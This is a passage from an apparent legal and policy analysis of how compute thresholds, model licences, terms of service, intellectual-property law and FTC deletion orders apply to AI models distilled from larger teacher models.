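Pistillo and Villalobos were worried about a simple manoeuvre. A developer trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student that is below the threshold and nearly as capable. They propose two ways to stop this:

1. A student falls under the law whenever its teacher is above the threshold, however little computing the student took.
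2. When a developer uses distillation, the threshold drops by the amount of computing that distillation saves, which they put at up to ten times. That would mean 10²⁵ operations in the United States and 10²⁴ in the EU.

The results for the running example differ considerably:

| Rule | What it compares | Is the student covered? |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as signed, distillation run only | $670 with $5 million | No |
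| RAISE Act as signed, base included | about $5 million with $5 million | Borderline |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 2.9×10²⁴ with 10²⁶ | No |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 2.9×10²⁴ with 10²⁵ | No |
| First proposal | the teacher's 4×10²⁶ with 10²⁶ or 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Second proposal, United States | 2.9×10²⁴ with 10²⁵ | No |
| Second proposal, EU | 2.9×10²⁴ with 10²⁴ | Yes |

The first proposal is close to the join rule, so it covers harmless students and leads to label creep. It also requires the student's maker to know how many operations it took to train the teacher, which closed providers often don't disclose. And it misses every student of a teacher just below the threshold.

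The second proposal covers those students, but the factor of ten is weakly supported. Much of the evidence for it concerns model size. One student, for example, had 7.5 times fewer parameters than its teacher. In the paper's chart of performance against training compute, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Another student took 50 times less compute than its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of these experiments were not designed to measure savings. So many developers now train on another model's output that a lower threshold for them would also soon become the ordinary one.

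They expected the burden on regulators to be light. At the end of 2024 they counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10²⁵ operations and fewer than 40 above 10²⁴. They also noted that a team of six had made one of the best-known distilled models, so the number of organisations could grow quickly.

Neither the US nor the EU adopted the proposal. The American threshold it would have amended was in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and in July the European Commission chose not to count the teacher's training. SB 53 does address part of the manoeuvre, since its duties begin when a developer trains a frontier model, even if the developer keeps that model in-house.

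### Licences that name distilled models

The owner of a published model can write a definition that lawmakers have avoided, and simply declare that a student is a derivative.

OpenRAIL licences let anyone use a model but forbid a list of harmful uses. Under the 2022 version released with the image generator Stable Diffusion, a model is a derivative if patterns from the original's weights, activations or output were transferred to it to make it perform similarly. The licence gives distillation and synthetic data as examples. Anyone who distributes a derivative must pass the list of forbidden uses on to the next user.

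Google's terms for the first three generations of its open Gemma models contain almost the same definition, but state that outputs themselves are not derivatives. A user can publish Gemma's answers without conditions, but a model trained on them to perform like Gemma inherits Gemma's use restrictions. Google released Gemma 4 in 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such rule, so whether a model distilled from Gemma carries restrictions depends on the version.

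Both definitions depend on the purpose of the training. A student trained to copy a chatbot's general abilities clearly meets them. It is less clear whether one trained only to translate menus "performs similarly". A model used only to score the training data probably passes on no restrictions, since nobody was trying to make the student resemble it.

Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using the models' outputs to improve other language models. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta replaced the ban with a naming requirement, which the Llama 4 licence keeps. Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to create, train or improve a model, and then distributes that model, must put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. This requirement applies regardless of purpose and, read literally, applies even if a Llama model only scored the answers that a student model trained on.

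Developers don't always follow the Llama licence's rule that the names of derived models must begin with "Llama". Nvidia followed it when naming Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, but DeepSeek distilled R1 into a Llama model and named the result DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

DeepSeek released R1 itself under the permissive MIT licence and stated that people may distil it to train other models. A month earlier, it had released the first version of V3 under its own licence, which defined derivatives much as OpenRAIL does. It then released the revised V3 in March 2025 under the MIT licence. Versions of a model with the same name can therefore have different terms, so a developer should save the licence that came with the exact files it used.

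A permissive licence also waives only the licensor's own rights. If R1 did learn from OpenAI's models, DeepSeek's permission to distil R1 does not affect any claim OpenAI may have.

### Why terms of service stop at the account holder

In variant B, the outsider accepted the provider's terms to open an account. If those terms forbid training a competing model, the provider can sue the outsider for breach of contract. If the outsider then sells the student to a hospital, the terms normally don't bind the hospital, because it never agreed to them. The provider might have a claim against the hospital if the hospital had encouraged the outsider to break the terms, but not merely because the hospital uses the student.

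A copyright licence can apply to people who never agreed to it, because copying a protected work without permission is unlawful for them too. This is why the conditions of an open-source licence apply to every copy of a program. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, and even if it does, distillation doesn't copy the teacher's weights. A licence that calls a student model a derivative may therefore bind only those who accepted it, just as terms of service do.

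Even a claim against the account holder may gain the provider little. Hulse, Newby and colleagues, in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, think unauthorised distillation would probably be a breach, but leave open whether the provider could recover lost profits or get a court to stop people using the student. Courts can issue such an order for a breach of contract when money is not enough, but these orders are unusual. An order that only bars the outsider from using the teacher would add little, since the provider can close the account itself.

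Hulse and colleagues also consider trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's property. eBay used it successfully in 2000 against a company collecting its auction listings. The provider would have to show some harm to its computers, and the claim mainly protects those computers, not what somebody later builds from the model's answers.

American computer-crime law has a similar limit. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, explains that an ordinary breach of terms generally doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*. Under that decision, the test is whether a user entered an off-limits part of the system, regardless of their purpose. Somebody who returns under a false identity after the provider has cut off access has a weaker defence. In *United States v. Cuomo*,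 an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public website to get protected records. Sokhansanj considers this the more promising route against mass distillation. It depends on how the distiller gained access, so it would not help against an outsider who used one honest account.

### Copyright, patents and trade secrets

To reach the hospital, the provider needs a right that binds strangers. Intellectual property can do this, but each kind meets an obstacle in distillation:

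| Right | Does it bind somebody who accepted no terms? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Yes | The answers usually have no human author, and the student contains none of the teacher's code |
| Patent | Yes | The provider needs a patent that covers the distillation, and proof that it took place |
| Trade secret | Yes, if they know or should know that somebody took it improperly | The provider sells the answers to the public |

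Sokhansanj rules out copyright as a way to restrict distilled models. The parts of a model that copyright could protect, such as its software, don't pass to the student through the model's answers, and American law protects AI-generated text only where a human contributed enough of the expression. He also thinks giving AI companies control over text they did not write would be bad policy. Hulse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and add that it would be hard to call the student a copy of the teacher, because the two can have different designs and copyright protects expression, not lists of numbers. Franceschelli and colleagues' theory that a model derives from the works it trained on would not help the provider much either, because it favours the people who created those works.

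The two sources disagree on patents. Hulse and colleagues think a patent "may be a silver bullet". A company with a novel teacher could claim the whole process of generating answers from it and training a student on them, and even any resulting student. Such a patent would cover the hospital's copy as well as the outsider's conduct. They note that about four in five patent suits between competitors that ended in a finding of infringement led to a permanent injunction. That figure excludes cases that settled or failed earlier. The provider would also have to prove which teacher the student learned from. Hulse and colleagues suggest watermarks for this, but watermarks work poorly when only a little of the training text carries them. Sokhansanj calls patents a poor fit and notes that the leading AI companies have not accused distillers of infringing any.

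The argument over trade secrets is more evenly balanced. A company can keep a trade secret only by making reasonable efforts to protect it, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers from its model. American trade-secret law also generally allows reverse engineering, or learning how a product works by studying it. Sokhansanj concludes that a trade-secret claim based on distillation as the companies describe it is very unlikely to succeed.

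The best argument on the other side is again the aggregation problem. A distiller with thousands of coordinated accounts can learn far more about a model than any ordinary customer, and one court has accepted a similar argument. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a company had collected life-insurance quotes in bulk from a website where anybody could request them one at a time. The appeals court let a trade-secret claim proceed because the company had allegedly taken enough of the underlying database to become a competitive threat. Sokhansanj replies that the case involved a private database and allegations of copied code, and that distillation involves neither. The first difference is less clear than he suggests, since a developer also keeps a model's abilities private and sells them in small pieces. But a court can compare databases of quotes line by line, and it is much harder to say which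 secret a student model contains.

Sokhansanj acknowledged in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full private reasoning or token probabilities, but he saw no evidence that they were doing so. OpenAI has now described operators who did extract protected reasoning. Providers take steps to hide that reasoning and don't sell it, so a trade-secret claim over a student trained on it would be much stronger than one over the student in variant B, which learned from ordinary answers. A successful claim could also reach a buyer who knew where the student's training data came from. Courts have given little guidance so far. One recent lawsuit included a trade-secret claim over jailbreaking, but the parties settled before a court ruled on it.

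### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, has made companies delete models because of the data used to build them. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app maker Everalbum, which the commission had accused of misleading users about facial recognition, agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with its users' facial data. A 2022 settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, used the same wording for models built with children's personal information. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete what it had built from shoppers' photos and to tell other companies to do the same.

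The phrase "in whole or in part" makes this almost a join rule, with no minimum share. If Everalbum had first distilled its face model into a smaller one for phones, the student would never have trained on a user's photo, but Everalbum would still have developed it partly with those photos, through the teacher. It seems sensible to read the orders as covering the student, because otherwise a company could keep the benefit of the data by distilling the model before deleting it. Jagielski and colleagues' finding that distillation barely protects some records also supports this reading. However, these orders came from settlements, not court rulings, and their application to a student is untested.

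FTC deletion orders also bind only the company that the FTC acted against, not everyone who used its model. If the FTC ordered the developer in variant A to delete the teacher, the developer would probably have to delete its student too, while the outsider in variant B could keep an equally good one. Providers can't readily rely on these orders either, because the FTC's cases concerned people whose data a company had misused, whereas a distiller who breaks a provider's terms has wronged another business.

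For the developer in variant A, the practical risk is in the training data. If it turns out that the developer had no right to use some of the private code or personal records the teacher was trained on, it will need a list of every student trained on that teacher's answers and every copy it has given away.
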